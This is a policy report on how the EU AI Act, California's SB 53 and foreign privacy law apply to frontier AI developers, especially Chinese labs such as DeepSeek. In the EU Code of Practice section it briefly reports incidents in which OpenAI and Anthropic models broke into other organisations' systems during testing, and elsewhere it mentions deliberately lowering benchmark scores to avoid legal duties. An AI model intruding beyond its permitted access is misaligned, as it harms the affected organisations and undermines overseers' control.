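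High-Flyer does not publish its revenue, but it reportedly managed about 70 billion yuan (around $10 billion) at the end of 2025, after returns of more than 50 percent that year. If it took a fifth of its investors' profits, a common rate for hedge funds, and little new money came in during the year, its fees would have been roughly $700 million. That would put DeepSeek over the $500 million revenue threshold even if it earned almost nothing from its models. With lower fees or large inflows, their combined revenue could fall below the threshold. Revenue matters only if DeepSeek also passes the compute threshold.

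### Where the Chinese labs probably fall

Chinese labs often publish a model's size and the amount of its training data, which is enough to roughly estimate its pre-training compute. The estimate is about six times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, multiplied by the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses for each token. Many recent models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, so they take much less compute to train than models of the same total size that use all of them.

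| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

All three were trained with well over 10^23 FLOP but less than 10^25, so the EU classes them as general-purpose models but does not presume that they pose systemic risk. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed American investors and officials in January 2025, was a further-trained version of V3 and probably also fell below 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei had models above that threshold by mid-2025.

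The larger Chinese models of 2026 have probably passed the EU's upper line as well, though this is partly a guess. If a model the size of Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max used 100 billion parameters at a time and trained on 40 trillion tokens, its pre-training would take about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach California's line, the developer would have to use about three times that much additional compute for reinforcement learning and other later training, which seems unlikely, though not impossible.

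ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are the Chinese developers most likely to have passed 10^26, because they have the most money and keep some of their largest models closed. Any of the three that passed it would immediately be a large frontier developer. By contrast, Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, had 2025 revenue far below $500 million, and Moonshot probably did too. Alibaba bought about a third of Moonshot in 2024, but a stake of that size would not normally make the two companies affiliates.

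For the fifteen main developers, the position in early December 2026 is roughly this:

| Developer | Model above 10^25 FLOP (EU)? | Model above 10^26 (SB 53)? | Above $500 million in 2025, with affiliates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Very likely | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Very likely | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Likely | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
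| Microsoft | Likely | Unknown | Yes |
| Amazon | Likely | Unknown | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | Unlikely | Probably not |
| DeepSeek | Likely | Unlikely | Possibly, through High-Flyer |
| Alibaba | Likely | Possible | Yes |
| Moonshot | Likely | Unlikely | Probably not |
| Zhipu | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| MiniMax | Unknown | Unlikely | No |
| ByteDance | Yes | Possible | Yes |
| Tencent | Likely | Possible | Yes |

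Most "Yes" entries in the compute columns are based on reasonably good outside estimates, since few of these companies have confirmed a number. None of these distinctions affects whom the Interim Measures cover.

### Does compute still pick out the right models?

Compute has practical advantages as a legal test. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but can only guess at the finished model's abilities. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold excludes nearly all small companies and academic groups.

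*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to identify which models regulators should look at, then evaluating those models to determine which safeguards they need. It also recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures. The EU's system is closer to this than California's, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold, consider rebuttals, and change the threshold through a delegated act without reopening the whole law.

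The main problem with compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, for example with better data or model designs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale and estimates these gains at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year later, and would drop below the EU's upper threshold after about fifteen months. Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and omits SB 1047's separate test for fine-tuned models.

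A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad, because if developers keep spending more, a growing number of models that are no longer close to the frontier will pass it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It also considers a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, which would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. With a relative threshold, though, a developer would need to know how much compute its most secretive competitor had used.

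Legislators should raise the threshold or make it relative if the number of large models grows as the 2025 forecasts suggested, but lower it if frontier developers need less compute. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence for lowering SB 53's threshold, but it comes from one company, which considers itself more efficient than its competitors. The largest models may also still be above 10^26 operations. Nesov's rough figures suggest that matching the first version of Claude Fable 5 would take about that much compute, even with the efficiency gains of 2026.

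When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish says the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because more Claude models would be regulated. Like SB 53, the change would also bind more of Anthropic's competitors.

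David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes a 10^25 FLOP threshold. He argued on 30 November that it would burden smaller developers and favour established companies that can afford compliance, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He also said the threshold was about a hundred times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models. Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed that 10^27 was far too high a figure for most of that year's Claude models.

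Whether his worry about small companies is justified depends on how legislators write the change. Of the twelve developers on Epoch's list, a revenue test would be most likely to protect Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu. If California lowered the threshold for every frontier developer, these three might have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. If it lowered the threshold only for companies with revenue above $500 million, the change would mainly affect businesses such as Meta, ByteDance and Nvidia, which can easily afford to comply. However, a small company with a very capable model would then still avoid the heavier duties.

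Direct measures of capability avoid some of these difficulties, but they are harder to turn into rules. OpenAI has proposed that labs pace their work partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. For example, pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, where a model learns much of what makes it useful for coding and science. Benchmark scores do reflect that stage, but a developer learns them only after training and could deliberately lower a model's score on a test that determined the developer's legal duties.

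### California's review

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on updating SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make the changes. The entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows the due date but no filed report.

Under the act, the department must prefer tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know early whether it is covered. No single measure meets all three criteria well. Compute is simple and known early, but outsiders can't easily check it. They can check capability by testing a model after its release, but that is too late for a company that wants to know its duties before training. Revenue is easy to verify for a listed company but not for an unlisted one like High-Flyer. The department must also consider similar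 thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition if one exists and fits the act's purposes.

The California Department of Technology accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Anthropic's figures came six months later. The department can still use them because the act requires it to assess recent evidence, but it has had less than a month to do so.

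The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations on 18 November for state safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow, along with independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. If the legislature adopted them without a size exemption, a developer could have duties in California even if its model was trained with far less than 10^26 operations. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues for keeping SB 53 focused on the frontier and updating the definition as developers' capabilities grow.

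## Who signed the EU Code of Practice, who refused, and what difference does it make?

Six of the fifteen main frontier developers have signed all of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed one of the Code's three chapters. Meta has refused to sign, and none of the seven Chinese developers appears on the public list. Signing affects how a company shows that it complies with the AI Act and how the Commission supervises it, but not whether the Act applies. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as Google for a similar model on the EU market.

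The code gives practical ways to meet duties that the Act describes only in general terms. Thirteen independent experts chosen by the AI Office drafted it, with comments from more than 1,400 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The transparency and copyright chapters are meant for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few that have a model with systemic risk.

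### The list and how it has changed

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. Besides the six frontier developers, they are IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, WRITER and Bria AI; the German companies Black Forest Labs and Aleph Alpha; Fastweb, Domyn and Almawave from Italy; Pleias and LINAGORA from France; and three lesser-known firms, Open Hippo, Dweve and AI Studio Delta. The page listed xAI separately because it signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission lists only signatories that agree to be named, so a company could have signed privately. A frontier developer would have little reason to keep its signature private, since public trust is one of the benefits the Commission advertises.

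The list of signatories has shrunk since April 2026. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign, in August 2025. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories plus xAI. By 1 August, eight of the 28, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had joined. None of the eight is a well-known model developer. The Commission gives no reason for the change, but signatories can withdraw at any time, so the eight may have left. The Commission may also have removed companies that had no model of their own.

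No frontier developer changed its position. Seven months after joining SpaceX, xAI was still listed under its own name as a signatory to the same single chapter. Meta has launched a new model family, Muse, but does not appear to have signed the code since. On 7 December it announced in *Meet Muse* (2026) that its Muse personal agent was available in the EU. If the agent runs on Meta's own Muse models, as its name suggests, Meta has placed them on the EU market and must show that they comply with the Act without relying on the code.

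The table also covers a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, as it stood on 18 November 2026.

| Developer | Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Labelling code, section for AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral | Signed in full | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed in full | Not listed |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Not listed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
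| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent | Not listed | Not listed |

### Why Meta and xAI objected

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He didn't identify those measures. According to TipRanks, he also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Siemens and Airbus, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". The letter shows that other companies also wanted a delay, but it is weak evidence that the code exceeds the Act.

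xAI explained its partial signature on 31 July. In the statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions "over-reach".

The European Commission rejects the charge that the code goes beyond the Act. It says in its published answers about the code that the code is guidance and neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. The code states in its opening pages that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Wayne Cleghorn, a lawyer who took part in one of the working groups, told TechInformed that the text was a consensus reached "under real time pressure" and would need to evolve.

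Meta has a point about the code's level of detail. For example, signatories to the copyright chapter commit to reducing the risk that their models reproduce protected works and to giving rightsholders a way to complain. Article 53 of the Act mentions neither step. On copyright, it requires a policy for complying with EU law, in particular for respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. The Commission can fairly reply that a code would be useless if it only repeated the Act, and that no company has to sign it. Meta's objection would be much stronger if the Commission treated the code's measures as the minimum for every company.

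Some companies signed despite similar complaints. Google warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe, according to Agence Europe. Microsoft's head of European government affairs said the Act "would benefit from simplification". Signing is therefore poor evidence that a company likes the rules. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline, although Meta may face closer supervision as a result.

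### Why are the Chinese developers absent?

No major Chinese model developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025 or on the September 2026 list. None of the seven appears to have explained why, so any account of their reasons is inference.

Some of them may not have signed because they have little to gain. A lab that mostly publishes weights and has few paying customers in Europe benefits little from easier dealings with the AI Office. This explanation fits DeepSeek better than ByteDance, which owns TikTok and has a large European business, though its main chatbot, Doubao, is aimed at China. Signing could also weaken a lab's legal position, because a company that had promised to follow the code would find it awkward to argue later that it had never placed a model on the EU market.

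Chinese developers may also be reluctant to give a foreign regulator details of their training data and security. American companies have similar worries about trade secrets, but a Chinese company must also consider its government's rules on sending data abroad. There is no public evidence that Beijing has told developers not to sign. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, has signed the labelling code, which is slight evidence against a general ban. But Lenovo sells hardware across Europe and isn't a frontier developer, so its decision reveals little about DeepSeek's.

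A developer that hasn't signed the code may still be following parts of the Act. MiniMax, for instance, hasn't signed but has published the summary of training content that the Act requires.

### What signing changes

A provider that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. The European Commission then focuses on checking whether the provider follows the code, according to its *General FAQ*.

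A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with those in the code. It also warns that such providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models for testing, because the Office will know less about how they work.

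The Commission applies this distinction chapter by chapter, so xAI can rely on the code for safety and security but is in the same position as Meta for transparency and copyright.

The gap analysis makes the voluntary code harder to avoid. Meta hasn't promised to follow the code's measures, but it may have to explain to the Commission why its own are as good. Mätzler says the first formal requests showed that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If the Office insisted on a close equivalent to every measure, Meta would have good grounds to object, because the Act lets providers choose other adequate means. A court would have to decide how much freedom that gives them.

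Signing may also reduce a fine. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when setting fines, though it doesn't specify a discount. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that signed the code and then ignored it would have a weak claim to either benefit.

Another advantage of signing has expired. The AI Office promised that, from August 2025 to August 2026, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The promise had limited value because the Commission had no enforcement powers over any model provider that year.

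A company can also withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, and if it updates the code, it will invite signatories to sign the new text.

Signatories can also discuss the code with the regulator through the Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office set up the taskforce on 2 February 2026 to help companies apply the code consistently, and chairs it, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). If these discussions shape how the Office interprets vague passages, Meta will have less influence over a standard that the Office may still use to judge it.

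### Has the Commission treated non-signatories differently?

There is no clear public evidence that the Commission has treated non-signatories more strictly than signatories since it gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it is known to have pursued furthest, both signed the whole code.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in two groups in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security. The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. She did not name the companies. She said the Commission had not written to every provider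 because it had already been in close contact with some.

That contact might be a benefit of signing, since the Commission had promised to work closely with signatories in particular. But Virkkunen did not say so, and a company can talk to the AI Office without signing.

The second group of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. The Commission chose companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered its informal questions. At least nine of them must have been missing from the public list of signatories, which had only 22 names, including xAI. However, the Commission's stated criteria did not depend on whether a company had signed, so signatories could meet them too.

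Signatories have neglected the summary. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the advocacy group Open Future criticised three of them for releasing new models without a meaningful summary. A year later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found problems among both signatories and non-signatories. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be lawful if Sol is only a modified version of Luna. xAI had published one for Grok, which the Act requires even though xAI rejected the transparency chapter. Most of the summaries the researchers graded received a C for transparency and a C- or D for usefulness. The grades reflect the lab's reading of the Act, and the AI Office may be less strict.

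The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic began with incidents in summer 2026, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. The AI Office asked both companies for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk notes that in November it asked for more, including how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

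On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing.

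These cases show that signing the Code doesn't protect a company from investigation after a serious incident. They provide little evidence about routine supervision, where non-signatories are supposed to face more questions. The Commission rarely names the companies it writes to, so Meta or DeepSeek could have received many more requests than Google without outsiders knowing.

### The separate code on labelling AI-generated content

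The EU has a second voluntary code, finished in 2026, on marking and labelling text, images, audio and video made with AI. Companies and reporters sometimes call both codes the "AI code of practice". The 2025 code covers what a model's developer tells regulators and business customers and how it manages risk, while the labelling code covers telling people that what they see or hear was made with AI.

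Its signatories are also a much broader group. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, just before the labelling duties took effect, and the European Commission counted 266 on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers of AI systems, 219 had signed the section for organisations that use them, and some had signed both. The signatories include Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania, so the total does not show how many AI developers have joined.

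Meta signed the section for providers, which suggests that it objects to the 2025 code in particular and is willing to accept some voluntary EU rules. xAI, Amazon and the seven Chinese developers signed neither section, although Amazon signed the 2025 code in full. Lenovo, which signed both sections, is the most prominent Chinese signatory. Any of these companies that offers a covered AI system in the EU still has to mark its output under Article 50 of the Act.

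## Which foreign rules do Chinese labs face in practice?

Foreign authorities have mostly used privacy law against Chinese labs and have hardly used AI law. In 2025, regulators in Italy, Germany and South Korea acted against DeepSeek over its handling of users' data. DeepSeek changed its service to satisfy South Korea, obeyed Italy's order only in part, and did not do what the German regulator asked. People could download its model weights throughout. As of early December 2026, the EU's AI Office does not appear to have publicly named a Chinese developer in any enforcement step.

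### How the labs sell abroad

DeepSeek serves foreign users directly from China. Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), recorded that the company has no offices or other establishments elsewhere. Its chatbot's website has been available in Italy since November 2023, and it released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025. In its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) names Hangzhou DeepSeek as the provider of these services and says that it stores users' data in China. The company also sells API access and publishes its models' weights.

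The other Chinese labs with large foreign followings mostly used companies in Singapore in 2025:

| Developer | Main ways of reaching users in the EU and US | Company behind the foreign service |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Website, app, API, open weights | Hangzhou DeepSeek, China |
| Alibaba | Qwen website, Alibaba Cloud API, open weights | Mainly Alibaba Cloud's Singapore company |
| Moonshot | Kimi website, app and API, open weights | Moonshot AI, Singapore |
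| Zhipu | Z.ai website and API, open weights | An affiliate in Singapore |
| MiniMax | Hailuo video generator, Talkie companion app, API, open weights | Nanonoble and Subsup, Singapore |
| ByteDance | AI tools in apps such as CapCut, BytePlus API, some open weights | BytePlus and other Singapore companies |

Selling from Singapore does not remove the AI Act's requirement for an authorised representative, because Singapore is outside the EU. But a Singapore company gives claimants someone to sue outside mainland China. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax for copyright infringement in a federal court in Los Angeles, alleging that Hailuo copied their characters. The defendants include Nanonoble, the Singapore company, and MiniMax's company in Shanghai.

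An office in the EU exposes a lab to much more enforcement. ByteDance's TikTok has a company in Dublin, and in May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data without adequate safeguards. TikTok appealed. DeepSeek openly stores Europeans' chats in China but has received no publicly known European fine. Ireland sent DeepSeek questions in January 2025. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators responded to the company, reports that a year later Ireland had published nothing about what followed.

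Labs also differ in how much they have to lose abroad. MiniMax reported in its Hong Kong listing prospectus that more than 70 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China. It also told investors about the Hollywood studios' lawsuit. Zhipu earned most of its revenue at home. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so companies now need a licence to supply it with American technology. The restriction doesn't forbid Americans to use Zhipu's models.

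### What DeepSeek has done to comply

DeepSeek has a representative in the EU, but apparently only for data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, usually requires a company outside the EU to appoint one if it offers services to people in the EU. In May 2025, after the Greek data protection authority issued an interim ruling, DeepSeek appointed Prighter, Mätzler's firm in Vienna. Appointing a representative under the AI Act is a separate step, as Friedl (2025) explains. Prighter could do both jobs, since it also represents model providers, but Mätzler does not publicly name DeepSeek among them.

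| Sign of compliance | DeepSeek, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data protection representative in the EU | Prighter, since May 2025 |
| Authorised representative under the AI Act | None found |
| Training-content summary in the AI Office's format | None found, though DeepSeek refers users to a document on its model and training methods |
| Notice to the AI Office about a model with systemic risk | None found, but a company need not announce one |
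| Safety framework under SB 53 | None found, and probably not required |

Some of these gaps may be lawful. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to make them comply with the AI Act. Both are open-weight models that probably fall below the systemic-risk threshold, so they may not need a representative even then. Both arguments are weaker for V4-Pro, which is newer and would not qualify for the open-source exception if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

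A missing training summary is also weak evidence that Chinese labs are unusually defiant. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had also failed to publish one, although OpenAI and xAI later did so for some models. MiniMax did publish a summary, which is consistent with its heavy dependence on foreign customers, but one company isn't enough to establish a pattern.

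### The cases against DeepSeek

No authority in these cases ordered anyone to take down DeepSeek's weights. The results for its app and website differed:

| Authority | Legal basis | Result | App or website afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian data protection authority, January 2025 | GDPR, including Articles 6, 12–14, 27 and 32 | Ban on processing the data of people in Italy | App left Italian stores, website still worked |
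| South Korean privacy commission, February–April 2025 | Personal Information Protection Act | DeepSeek suspended downloads and changed its service | App returned on 28 April |
| Greek data protection authority, May 2025 | GDPR, Article 27 | DeepSeek appointed a representative | No change |
| Berlin data protection commissioner, June 2025 | GDPR, Article 46(1), and Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Apple and Google did not remove the app | App still in German stores in January 2026 |
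| Italian competition authority, December 2025 | Consumer Code | DeepSeek promised warnings and terms in Italian | Website still worked |

#### Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025 and banned its data processing two days later. According to the order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

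The Garante found that the app was gone, but the website still worked and existing users could still log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, which is enough to bring a foreign company under the GDPR. Among other breaches, it found that DeepSeek had given users too little information, stored their data in China without the required safeguards, and had no EU representative. The order took effect as soon as DeepSeek received it, and breaking it can lead to fines and criminal penalties.

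Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that DeepSeek obeyed only part of the order. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained open to Italians. The ban was still in force a year later.

Meanwhile, DeepSeek cooperated with a different Italian authority, AGCM. In April 2025 AGCM opened a consumer protection case because it thought DeepSeek did too little to warn users that its chatbot could make things up. DeepSeek attended a hearing that September and offered to show permanent warnings in Italian, add further warnings to answers on subjects such as medicine and law, translate its terms of use, and work on reducing false answers. GALA's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that AGCM accepted these commitments, which DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out.

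The two Italian decisions are hard to reconcile. DeepSeek promised AGCM that it would show the Italian terms to anyone with an Italian IP address, but the Garante had banned it from processing the data of people in Italy, and an IP address can be personal data. The ban had changed little in practice. According to AGCM's file, its officials asked DeepSeek "Ciao, come stai?" on 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the Garante's order, and received a reply in Italian.

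The Italian commitments also weaken any claim that DeepSeek has stayed out of the EU market. In January 2025, the company told the Garante that it had no plans to enter Italy. By the end of the year, it was preparing Italian terms, which AGCM described as the site's first adaptation for a specific country. The European Commission could cite this as evidence that DeepSeek has placed a model on the EU market. DeepSeek could reply that its chatbot is free and that it doesn't advertise in Italy, but it also sells API access.

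Italian authorities also disagreed about which law applied. The communications regulator, AGCom, thought DeepSeek worked like a search engine and so came under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. AGCM rejected this, partly because users have to switch on the search function. AGCom reserved the right to act itself, so DeepSeek could face another case in Italy over similar conduct.

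#### Germany

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) considered DeepSeek subject to the GDPR because it offered its app in German, with a German description. On 6 May 2025 she asked the company to withdraw the app, stop sending users' data to China, or provide the safeguards that the GDPR requires for transfers abroad. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

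The report relied on Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to let people notify them of illegal content. A platform must review such a notice and decide what to do, but it does not have to agree with the notice. Apple and Google left the app in their German stores.

Her legal argument also had a weakness. She relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data outside the EU, which may not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users. Christakis and Raj point out that guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, exclude direct collection. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* raises the same issue, because users' messages go straight to servers in China without passing through a European company.

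DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements, such as keeping data secure and informing users. The Garante relied on these requirements, so its case was probably stronger. But Apple and Google had good reason to hesitate before removing an app from a national market on a disputed reading of privacy law.

#### South Korea

South Korea got much more from DeepSeek than Italy or Germany did. Its Personal Information Protection Commission contacted the company on 31 January 2025, about two weeks after the app's launch. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to Volcano Engine, a Beijing cloud company owned by ByteDance, without telling them or getting their consent.

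DeepSeek removed its app from Korean stores on 15 February, although existing users could keep using it. Over the next two months it appointed a local representative, published a Korean privacy policy, added age checks and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. It also stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the data it had already sent, and DeepSeek agreed. The app returned on 28 April. The commission planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year.

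Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean commission's record of tough enforcement and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interests. The two regulators also asked for different things. Most of the Korean changes were fairly cheap and did not require DeepSeek to move its servers. The Berlin commissioner gave DeepSeek the choice of leaving German app stores, ending the data flow to China or proving that data there had protection equivalent to the EU's. DeepSeek could hardly prove that, because Chinese authorities have powers to obtain data. Its cooperation in Seoul is therefore limited evidence that it would have obeyed a tougher regulator in Berlin.

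### Security restrictions

Many governments have banned their own staff from using DeepSeek. On 24 January 2025, four days after the release of R1, the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek. The Pentagon began blocking it on its unclassified network on 28 January, after some employees had used it for about two days. NASA followed on 31 January. Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Canada and several European countries introduced similar bans covering government devices.

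A government needs no authority over DeepSeek to impose these bans, because they apply only to the government's own employees and computers. They impose no duties on the company, and the public in those countries can still use its services. The bans also tend to treat the app and the weights alike, although the risks differ. Using the app sends data to China, but an agency can run the weights on its own computers without sending data there.

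In February 2025, Luxembourg's data protection authority advised people not to install DeepSeek's model files in their IT systems, and not to enter personal or confidential information in the online service. This was one of the few warnings that clearly covered the weights. The Dutch authority warned users that they might be uploading other people's data to China without permission. These warnings did not bind DeepSeek, but they gave employers a reason to be careful.

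The United States has also put diplomatic pressure on Chinese labs. In an April 2026 cable, the State Department told its diplomats to raise alleged theft from American AI companies with foreign governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The alleged theft included distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. The cable made accusations against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies but imposed no legal duty on them.

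### Has AI law left them alone?

The EU AI Act has probably changed Chinese labs' behaviour very little so far. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the reported recipients of the AI Office's August 2026 requests about security.

This may have more to do with that summer's incidents at American labs than with the companies' nationality, since the Office's small evaluation unit had to choose what to examine first. The Commission may well have sent its separate copyright requests to Chinese labs too, because a missing training summary was one reason for sending them and DeepSeek does not seem to have published one. Euractiv reported that a company that ignores such a request can receive another, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

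*EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reports that the EU is also testing Chinese models to learn what they can do as it strengthens its response to AI-related cyber risks. Such tests could alert the AI Office to a model that deserves attention, but they don't mean that the office has opened a case.

SB 53 is even less relevant to most Chinese labs, because their models are unlikely to have passed its compute threshold. The Hollywood studios' case against MiniMax is a better example of a Chinese lab facing American law in California, and it is a private suit under copyright law that predates generative AI.

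### Do app stores and customers pass the rules on?

App stores, cloud hosts and business customers could in principle make foreign developers comply. So far they have mainly affected which Chinese products people in the West use, and in what form, and there is much less evidence that they have made the labs themselves change.

The app stores are the clearest example. DeepSeek itself removed its app in Italy and South Korea. When the Berlin commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing it, they left it up. But they did remove apps when a law exposed them directly to penalties. In January 2025, a US law made it illegal for app stores to distribute TikTok and other ByteDance apps unless ByteDance sold its American business, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. Apple and Google took down TikTok, CapCut and ByteDance's AI homework app, Gauth. They restored the apps in February,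 after the Trump administration assured them it would not enforce the law against them.

Cloud companies have made it easier to use Chinese models without relying on a Chinese service. Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek's R1 within about ten days of its release. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that the company did not let employees use DeepSeek's app because it was worried about data going to China and about propaganda. Microsoft still offered the model to customers on its own cloud, and Smith said the company had altered it to remove harmful effects. Hosting the model this way dealt with the main privacy complaint without requiring DeepSeek to change anything.

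Business customers have a similar option, and more of them seem to be taking it. In August 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) described growing adoption. A month earlier, Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the Commerce Secretary with concerns about American companies' increasing reliance on Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face by March 2026.

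A company that pays for a model's API can demand documents and legal guarantees before it signs a contract, but one that downloads free weights has nobody to negotiate with and may not even know whose model it is using. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about businesses unknowingly relying on Chinese AI inside "open-source" software. Such businesses can hardly pass legal requirements back to the original developer.

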